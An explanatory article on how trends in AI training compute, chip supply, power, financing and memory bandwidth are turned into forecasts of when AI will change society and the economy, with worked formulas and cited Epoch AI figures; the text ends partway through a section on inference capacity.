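# From AI computing trends to the timing of social and economic change

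## How computing trends are turned into dates

Compute-based forecasting extends trends in the computing power, or "compute", that goes into artificial intelligence (AI) systems to estimate when those systems will reach some level of ability. Forecasters rely on compute because they can count it. Chip makers report their sales, and outsiders can estimate how much arithmetic went into a given model. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) rate compute trends "high" for robustness as a signal and predictions of a particular year "low". To get from a compute trend to a particular year, a forecaster has to make an assumption at each step.

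Forecasters usually predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Some forecasters instead predict the arrival of transformative AI, AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

### The chain

Almost every forecast of this kind assumes the same sequence of causes. Companies buy chips, and some of the chips' computing power goes into building AI models. Better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing. The models first do better on tests and later become able to take over tasks that people are paid to do. Once enough firms use them for those tasks, work and output change.

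| Link | What forecasters measure |
|---|---|
| Spending and chips | Dollars spent, chips sold, arithmetic per dollar |
| Physical compute | Operations that go into building or running models |
| Effective compute | Physical compute, adjusted for better methods |
| Measured ability | Test scores, length of task an AI can finish |
| Automated tasks | Share of paid tasks an AI can do |
| Adoption | Share of firms and workers using AI, and for what |
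| Social and economic change | Productivity, employment, output, laws |

The measurements get worse as the forecast moves from computing to its economic effects. A chip maker's revenue is easy to look up, but nobody has listed every task in the economy and marked which ones AI can do.

Sarma and colleagues divide the later part of the chain into three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. It is then deployed in widely used products and workflows, and finally it begins to have measurable effects on society. They call conflating these stages a critical source of confusion. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The economist is forecasting a societal transition, which here means a change in work, production or institutions large enough to show in a country's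 aggregate statistics or its laws.

The chain also feeds back on itself, since economic growth funds more chips and AI systems help with AI research. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, describes the whole loop in equations.

### FLOP, training and inference

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP is the total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Ten thousand of these chips at full speed would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, a threshold used in European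 law.

Forecasters work in orders of magnitude because the numbers are so large. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and three are a factor of a thousand. Growth of 5x a year is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, because 10^0.7 is roughly 5. On this scale, growth rates that would otherwise be multiplied can be added.

Compute has two main uses, training and inference. Training creates a model by processing a very large body of data and adjusting the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Inference is running the finished model to do work. Erdil and colleagues treat training as a fixed cost, since a company can copy a finished model as often as it likes, and inference as a recurring cost, since every use takes more compute.

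Training compute and inference compute can partly substitute for each other. A model that works longer on a problem, or tries many answers and keeps the best, can match a model with more training. In *GATE*, each order of magnitude of training compute is equivalent to one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute, within limits. For example, a hundredfold increase in inference compute might raise a model trained with 10^30 FLOP to the level of one trained with 10^31. A threshold based only on training compute doesn't account for this substitution.

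Effective compute adjusts training compute to account for better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it, as researchers often do, as physical training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a level of performance that used to take 3 × 10^24, efficiency has tripled, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP now counts as 3 × 10^24 effective FLOP. The usual name for this kind of gain is algorithmic efficiency, although much of it may come from better training data.

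Effective FLOP are measured relative to the methods of a base year. Two forecasts that both put the requirement at "10^32 FLOP" therefore differ if one measures it relative to 2023 methods and the other relative to 2026 methods.

### What passing a gate means

A gate is a measurable condition that, according to a forecast or rule, must be met before the next stage begins. It may be a necessary condition, without which the stage cannot start; an indicator, which usually accompanies the stage but does not guarantee it; or a trigger, a value at which someone has agreed to act. People often switch between these senses, which changes what a date means.

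Enough computing power is necessary for human-level AI but doesn't guarantee it. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts of when computer hardware would match the human brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. The Fugaku supercomputer ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s that same year, 400 times that estimate, but human-level AI did not arrive. Carlsmith explains that someone still has to create the software, which in machine learning means training, and training involves running the system a great many times. Moravec and Kurzweil knew that software was a separate problem and had further arguments about it, but readers can easily miss those arguments when a chart shows only hardware overtaking the brain.

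The opposite mistake is to treat an amount of compute that would be enough as the amount required. Carlsmith compares the brain to an old bridge. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough to cross the river, but a cleverer builder might use fewer. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a 2023 forecast of transformative AI, starts by estimating the compute a model would need before a human judge could hardly tell its scientific writing from a scientist's. Epoch AI calls this estimate a soft upper bound, because a method that needs less compute may exist. An upper bound suggests a latest date, if the assumptions behind it hold and someone pays for the training run, while a necessary amount gives an earliest date. Forecasts often report a single year without making clear whether it is an earliest or a latest date.

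Some forecasts consist entirely of necessary conditions. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed steps in software, hardware and politics that they considered necessary. They estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied these estimates, which ranged from 16% to 95%, to get 0.4%. The multiplication is sound, but the result depends heavily on whether every step is necessary. For example, ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%. If one of them is avoidable, the figure rises to 1%, and if three are, it rises to nearly 3%.

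Training compute can also be a misleading indicator. It usually rises with ability, and Heim and Koessler consider it the best early sign regulators have, but they call it an imperfect proxy for risk. For example, developers can use a large model to train a small one, a method called distillation, and get a capable model with little training compute. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, so someone watching only for large training runs would have missed it.

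A trigger works because people have agreed on it. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless shown otherwise, and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. One more hour of training can push a model past this threshold and change its provider's duties while barely changing the model's abilities, so the threshold should not be read as an estimate of where danger starts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute should serve as an initial filter for closer scrutiny and should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

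The same measurement can be both an indicator of progress and a trigger for action. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their longer timelines once AI systems can finish software projects of several weeks on their own. That ability is an indicator of progress, but it becomes a trigger only for an agency that has decided in advance how it will respond.

### The formula

The step from growth rates to a year takes one line of algebra. Let C0 be today's effective compute in the largest training runs and T the effective compute that the next stage requires. Each year physical training compute grows by a factor gC and algorithmic efficiency by a factor gS. After n years effective compute is C0 × (gC × gS)^n. Setting that equal to T and taking logarithms gives:

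years to threshold = log10(T / C0) / (log10 gC + log10 gS)

The top of the fraction is the distance in orders of magnitude, and the bottom is the speed in orders of magnitude a year.

Suppose the next stage needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, training compute grows 5x a year (about the current trend in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*), and efficiency grows 3x a year. The threshold is then 3 orders of magnitude away. Effective compute grows by 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, so it reaches the threshold in about 2.5 years. The table shows the results for different inputs. All the numbers are illustrative.

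| Orders of magnitude to go | Compute growth a year | Efficiency growth a year | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5x | 3x | 2.55 |
| 5 | 5x | 3x | 4.25 |
| 1 | 5x | 3x | 0.85 |
| 3 | 2x | 3x | 3.86 |
| 3 | 2x | 2x | 4.98 |

If T is wrong by a factor of 100, the date moves by only 1.7 years either way, so forecasters can disagree enormously about how much compute AGI needs and still name years close together. This holds only while growth is fast. In the last row of the table, with both factors at 2x, the same error moves the date by 3.3 years.

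The growth rates matter at least as much, and the growth rate of efficiency is poorly known. Epoch AI estimates it at around 10x a year, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. If compute grows 5x a year, the three-orders-of-magnitude increase in the example takes 3 years at the low end of that range and about 1.3 years at the high end.

The two growth rates are also linked. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model investment in compute as a source of algorithmic progress, so slower compute growth also slows efficiency growth. Cutting compute growth to 2x while leaving efficiency growth at 3x gives 3.9 years, whereas cutting both to 2x gives 5 years.

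Forecasters split the inputs in different ways, which makes double counting easy. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), multiplies annual factors of 1.5x for better hardware, 2.5x for more investment and 3x for algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10x a year. The first two factors together correspond to gC, the growth of training compute, so multiplying gC by the improvement in chips would count that improvement twice.

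Fuller models use the same basic calculation but replace the single numbers with ranges. The Epoch AI model of 2023 multiplies algorithmic progress, dollars invested and FLOP per dollar, and checks each year whether the product exceeds T. It repeats this many times, drawing each input at random from a range, and the share of simulations that have crossed T by a given year is the probability of crossing it by then. With the default settings, the median is 2029, the 10th percentile is 2025 and the 90th is 2084. The 90th percentile is so late partly because the model caps algorithmic gains and the share of world output that can be spent on one training run. A simulation that reaches those caps before T may take decades longer to cross it, which cannot happen in the simple formula because growth never slows.

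### Where the formula stops

The formula assumes that T exists, which is open to dispute for AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that its builders had succeeded and had an immediate effect on the world. They argue that no level of AI capability is that unmistakable or has such an immediate effect. AI abilities are also uneven. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. They respond that a definition of AGI that includes every task stays coherent however uneven progress is.

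That rescues the concept but doesn't make T any easier to estimate. More practically, Toner argues in *The term AGI is almost useless* that anyone predicting a sudden change should name the milestone that would trigger it and explain why. Full automation of AI research is one candidate. A forecaster can at least try to estimate how much compute a specific ability requires, and that estimate can be proved wrong.

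These forecasts also leave out what happens after the threshold is reached, including how long adoption takes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, as it did for electricity and computing, because firms have to build products, retrain staff and reorganise. Sarma and colleagues accept the historical pattern but doubt that it will simply repeat, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once.

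Two forecasts that Epoch AI published in 2023 show how much this can affect a date. The interactive model dates the arrival of transformative AI to the year effective compute passes T. It defines transformative AI by what would follow if people deployed it widely, so the date doesn't require wide deployment to have happened. In *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Matthew Barnett instead required visible consequences, chiefly world output 30% above its previous yearly peak. He also allowed for regulation, other delays and the chance that the model was wrong. The interactive model's median is 2029 and Barnett's was 2045.

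## Growth in training compute and its limits

The yearly growth of training compute, gC in the formula, is calculated from estimates of the compute used in individual training runs. Developers often don't publish how many operations a run took, so outsiders have to estimate the number. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a database of AI models, describes two main methods.

### Estimating a single run

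The first method counts operations. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, a model uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, a calculation of how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, which costs about 4 FLOP more. That gives a widely used rule:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the data

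Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, each used once, takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts toward this estimate.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach, typically 30–50% in large runs because chips spend time waiting for data. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. With a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 95 days of training, the total is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.2 × 10^25 at 50%.

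If a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. These estimates can't be used as evidence that more compute raises test scores, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of any study of that question.

Estimates of training compute have large margins of error. Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", which means it has 90% confidence that the true value is within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, respectively, in either direction. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because the chip count and training duration come from second-hand reports. When training compute grows 5x a year, a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth, and a factor of 31 equals more than two years.

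The growth rate is known more precisely than the compute used in any single run, because it is estimated from many models over several years. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4x to 6x a year. Recent data are limited, though. In mid-2026 the largest known training run was still the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 5x a year, the record should have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year later. Either no developer had trained a model that large, or one had without disclosing enough for outsiders to tell.

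### More chips, longer runs and better chips

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these for leading models since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile | Approximate share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | 33% |
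| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | 27% |

The three factors multiply to about 3.6x a year. This is somewhat below the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period, because many models' records lack at least one factor. Rising utilisation may have contributed a further factor of 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models had usable data.

A third of the growth in training compute came from longer training runs. That source of growth will end first, because a lab can buy more chips each year but can't keep lengthening its runs without delaying its models.

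### Four growth rates

Epoch AI published these figures in November 2026:

| Quantity | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5x |
| Cost of training | 3.5x |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49x |

Differences in spending growth explain most of the gap between these growth rates. If developers spend 3.5 times as much on training each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, training compute should grow 5.2x a year, close to the measured 5x. For the chip market as a whole, dividing the 2.5x growth in computing power by 1.49 implies that spending grows about 1.7x a year. Epoch AI found similar growth in company accounts, where capital spending by the hyperscalers (the big cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) has grown about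 70% a year.

So training compute outpaces chip sales because spending on the largest runs has grown about twice as fast as spending on chips in general.

The fit is partly luck, because the rates cover different periods and some are unsteady. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI puts the average at 36% to 66% a year. Cost growth also depends on the period. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that costs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016. Chip sales grew roughly 6x in 2023. Their growth has since slowed, and Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown to below 2.5x, though these may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

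### Why training can't outgrow the chip supply

If chip sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the world's stock of AI chips will eventually grow at that rate too. With training compute growing 5x a year, the largest training run's share of the stock's yearly computing output would double every year.

That share is still tiny. The combined computing power of different chips is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. Around 16 million of these were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At 40% utilisation they could perform about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, and the Grok 4 run used 0.25% of that. Even if the largest run's share doubled every year, it would take almost nine years to reach 100%.

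However, no lab has all the chips. If a lab has a tenth of the world's stock and puts half of its chips on one run for three months, the run uses 1.25% of the year's output, which is five times Grok 4's share. A share that doubles every year grows fivefold in a little over two years. To stay on trend after that, the lab has to train for longer, take chips from its other work or acquire a larger part of the world's supply.

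Labs have been taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock grew about 3x in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the stock and these rates persisted, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. If the stock grew 2.5x a year instead, in line with recent chip sales, they would have all of it in 3.4 years.

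From then on, the labs' compute could grow only as fast as the chip supply. To keep it growing 4x a year with chips improving 1.49x a year, the industry would have to multiply its capital spending by 2.7 every year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, in a world economy of a little over $100 trillion. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically. It doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, because even flat spending would keep adding chips for years.

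Slower growth in training compute delays the dates moderately. In the earlier example, where the next stage needs 1,000 times today's effective compute and efficiency grows 3x a year, cutting the growth of training compute from 5x to 2.5x a year moves the date from 2.5 years away to 3.4. The delay would be longer if slower compute growth also slowed algorithmic progress.

### Power and construction

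Electric power limits how many chips one site can run. The largest AI data centers now draw close to a gigawatt, enough to supply about a million American homes. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, and projected that the largest would need nine gigawatts in 2030. Growth has since been faster, with the record power draw of a single site doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, a record of one gigawatt at the end of 2026 would grow to nine gigawatts in the second half of 2029.

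Nine gigawatts is a lot of power to deliver to one site, but a lab can train across several connected sites, with some loss of efficiency. Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030, so it apparently doesn't expect power to stop them before then.

Construction is a tighter limit in the short run. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images, permits and company disclosures that a gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build. A company that wants a gigawatt site in early 2028 has to be building it already, so outsiders can see much of the next two years' capacity in advance.

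The largest known site at the end of 2026 is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects nothing much larger until the second half of 2027. Two sites more than twice that size, one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Meta's Hyperion, should open around the end of 2027 if construction stays on schedule. A 90-day training run using every chip at Colossus 2 at 35% utilisation would reach about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the compute used to train Grok 4. Until the larger sites open, a much bigger run at a single site would have to last longer.

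### Chip packaging

Packaging limits the global supply of AI chips. An AI chip needs its processor and memory mounted side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, and leading designs depend on CoWoS, a process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers.

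This limit has already applied once, in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC responded by expanding capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025 (midpoints of estimated ranges). The shortage then moved to high-bandwidth memory, where Epoch AI expects it to last through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

Processor wafers may be the next shortage, as Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to a more advanced manufacturing process. So far AI companies have been able to outbid phone and PC makers for wafers. They can't do the same for packaging and memory, because AI already uses nearly all of the supply. The packaging shortage suggests that lack of a component slows growth for a year or two while suppliers build capacity, rather than setting a fixed limit.

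### Money

Hyperscalers' capital spending has grown about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has grown about 23%. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of the year. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), it did so in the second quarter. The timing varies widely by company. On the same trends, Alphabet's spending would overtake its cash flow in early 2027, and Microsoft's would not until the third quarter of 2028. Amazon's spending was already close to its cash flow in early 2026, when The Next Web (2026) reported that the company's free cash flow over the previous twelve months had fallen to $1.2 billion from about $26 billion a year earlier.

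A profitable company that runs out of spare cash can keep building, but further growth depends on savings, lenders or shareholders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how willing lenders have been to fund Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly all of the $50 billion. About $34.5 billion of this pays for Google-designed chips supplied by Broadcom, which has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such promise and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the $30 billion.

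Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Anthropic's case supports that conclusion for 2026, but it is a favourable one. Its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, and a lab growing more slowly might not get the same terms. Most of the lenders also relied on the credit of Broadcom or Google. This evidence doesn't show in which year financing would limit growth, because that depends on whether AI revenue grows fast enough to keep lenders confident.

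### Run length

A lab that wants a model finished by a certain date can train it for too long, because a longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. A run of L years performs a number of operations proportional to L. But if chips and methods improve at a continuous rate g, those available at the start are worse than those available at the end by a factor of e^(gL). The finished model's effective compute is therefore proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g.

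If algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, g is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or about 1.4. The best length for a training run is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate in a range of 6 to 14 months. Epoch estimates that run length has grown 1.4x a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year, unless labs added chips faster.

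The best length for a training run is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows 10x a year, which is Epoch AI's more recent central estimate, the best length drops to 4.6 months, and training runs that lengthened on the same trend would have passed it in 2025.

### Why the largest run matters less than it did

Until 2024, forecasters could treat a lab's largest training run as a fair summary of what the lab could do. Nearly all of that run's compute went to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to be useful, took perhaps a hundredth as much. Labs then found they could greatly improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful attempts at problems.

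GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, yet it was better at many useful tasks, including coding. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), new post-training methods let a lab reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In principle, OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

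Chips were also scarce. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the kind of chip used for AI, at the start of 2025. He said a training run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Labs were scaling up post-training so quickly that it would soon use as much compute as pretraining, after which total training compute would have to rise again. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have meant a 56-fold increase. Some models did use far more, but they weren't clearly better than their rivals.

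The final run is also a small part of what a lab spends on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the estimated cost of released models with total spending on research compute at three companies. Final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, the last two both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and generating training data. Final runs probably made up a larger share of the operations performed, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

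Serving users also takes a large share of compute. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final runs were still about a tenth of research spending, they used only about 5% of the company's compute. OpenAI could then have made its largest run several times bigger without acquiring more chips, by cutting back on experiments. It could also have kept the run the same size and improved its models through better post-training or longer inference. In either case, the size of the run would have been a poor guide to the company's resources or its models' ability.

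Training compute is also hard to define. A lab can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the compute that went into the large model should then count towards the smaller one. The answer could determine whether the smaller model falls above or below a threshold.

A forecaster could track a lab's total compute instead. OpenAI's grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, a steadier rise than the change from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 suggests. But total compute includes the chips that serve customers, and it is hard for outsiders to observe. OpenAI is the only leading lab to have disclosed its capacity over time, in gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so DeepMind may have had much less compute than OpenAI or considerably more.

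## Memory bandwidth and how much AI can be run

A lab can finish training a model and still lack the chips to offer it to everyone who would pay for it. A chip running a trained model often spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. In that case, memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units, limits how fast it can run the model. H100-equivalents compare chips by arithmetic speed, so they are a poor guide to how many people a lab could serve.

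### How a model answers

Suppose a user pastes in an 8,000-token document and asks for a 1,000-token summary. The chip first processes all 8,000 tokens in parallel, a stage called prefill. For each token, it stores intermediate results called keys and values in the KV cache, so it doesn't have to process the document again later.

The second stage, decode, produces the summary one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token the chip has to read the model's weights (most of its parameters) and the user's whole cache from memory.

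Prefill and decode both take about 2 FLOP per weight for each token. During prefill, the chip can read a weight once and use it for thousands of tokens, but during decode it reads the weight again for every token. So arithmetic usually limits prefill, and memory bandwidth usually limits decode.

### The roofline rule

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline rule uses it to give an upper limit on speed:

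attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

On a graph of speed against intensity, this limit slopes upward and then goes flat at the chip's peak speed. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and reads 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), so the flat part begins at about 300 operations per byte.

A model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 GB. When decoding for one user, an H100 must read all the weights for each token. It can do this 48 times a second, which limits the user to 48 tokens a second. Because decoding takes only 2 operations per byte, the chip performs at most 6.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than 1% of its peak. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing, gives similar figures: one or two operations per byte when decoding for few users, on chips designed to perform 200 to 300 operations per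 byte.

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but a higher bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s, according to *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of chip specifications from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. That raises the limit to 69 tokens a second. The newer B200, at 8 TB/s, could reach 114. Storing each weight in half a byte would double the limit for all three chips.

### Serving many users at once

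Providers avoid most of this waste by batching, or generating tokens for many users together. The chip reads each weight once per step and uses it for everyone in the batch. With 150 users, the H100 in the example performs 300 operations per byte and reaches its peak computing speed. If the users' contexts are short enough to ignore, the chip produces about 7,100 tokens a second in total, and each user still gets about 48. Beyond 150 users, the total stops rising, so each user gets fewer tokens a second.

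Users share the weights, but each has a separate cache, which the chip must store and also read at every step. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla calculate that the cache for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, takes about 280 MB for 8,500 tokens. At that rate, 1 GB holds roughly 30,000 tokens. The table below gives each user of the 70 GB model 1 GB of cache and assumes as many users as fit in the rest of the chip's memory. The one-user column ignores the cache.

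| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Tokens a second, one user | Users that fit | Tokens a second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 48 | 10 | 420 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 69 | 71 | 2,400 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 114 | 110 | 4,900 |

Long contexts cut the H100's total output from about 7,100 tokens a second to 420. The H200 has only 1.4 times the bandwidth of the H100 but produces almost six times as many tokens, because seven times as many users fit in its memory.

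Large models run on many chips at once. Epoch AI modeled Kimi K2.6 running on a GB200 rack, which links 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. For requests with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, prefill takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user. Decoding the 1,000 tokens requires reading the weights a thousand times, which takes 868 milliseconds regardless of the number of users, and reading the caches, which adds half a millisecond per user.

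While decoding, the rack can also process new prompts with the arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle, a technique called chunked prefill. Total output then rises with the number of users up to about 870, where arithmetic becomes the limit. With 25,000-token prompts, the rack reaches that limit at only 130 users, because long prompts use up arithmetic as well as memory. The arithmetic needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, grows with the square of the context length.

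Another method, speculative decoding, uses a small model to predict several tokens ahead. The large model then checks these predictions in a single pass, so it reads its weights once for several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of decoding at a given batch size. It doesn't help with prefill, so total output rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.

### The memory wall

Arithmetic speed has improved much faster than memory speed for decades, which engineers call the memory wall. By Wing's figures, peak computing speed grew about 60,000-fold over two decades, while memory bandwidth grew 100-fold. From Nvidia's A100 to its Rubin chips, low-precision arithmetic became at least 56 times faster, while bandwidth grew 11-fold. Each generation therefore needs more operations per byte read from memory to reach its peak speed, so decoding for a few users uses a smaller share of the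 chip's computing capacity.

Total bandwidth has still grown quickly, because companies have bought so many chips. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million TB/s (range 68 to 75 million), and that this total has grown 4.1x a year (range 4.0x to 4.5x). It multiplied quarterly shipments by each chip's bandwidth. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch inferred the mix from public statements, such as one on how many H200s could go to China. The total includes some chips that nobody has installed yet and older ones that may have worn out.

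At 70 million TB/s, chips could read the 70 GB model a billion times a second. If each read served only one user, the chips could generate 35 tokens a second for about 29 million people at once. Batches of 100 short requests could raise that number to almost 3 billion. To estimate how many people AI companies can serve, forecasters therefore need to know batch sizes and context lengths as well as total bandwidth.

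The bandwidth comes from stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI found that AI chips used more than 90% of HBM output in 2025 and that prices spiked in early 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. If some of the 4.1x growth came from AI's rising share of HBM output, that part can't continue.

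### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, a broader measure that compares chips by how well they run models (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Besides FLOP/s, the index accounts for memory and for communication between chips. Both affect how much of a chip's peak speed a provider can use, as the H100 and H200 example shows for memory.

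Combining the index with chip sales gives an estimate of the world's total capacity. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied this method to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6×, so each unit of computing capacity could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

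A forecaster who used growth in computing capacity as a stand-in for growth in memory bandwidth would have underestimated total bandwidth at the end of the year by over 40%. If both rates held for a second year, actual bandwidth would be three times the estimate. One year of data can't show whether the gap reflects a lasting trend or a single jump as buyers switch to a new generation of chips, so the rates may not hold.

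### Will demand outrun supply?

Emberson and Sevilla used their model of the rack to estimate how much AI the world could run. They assumed that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025 served Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

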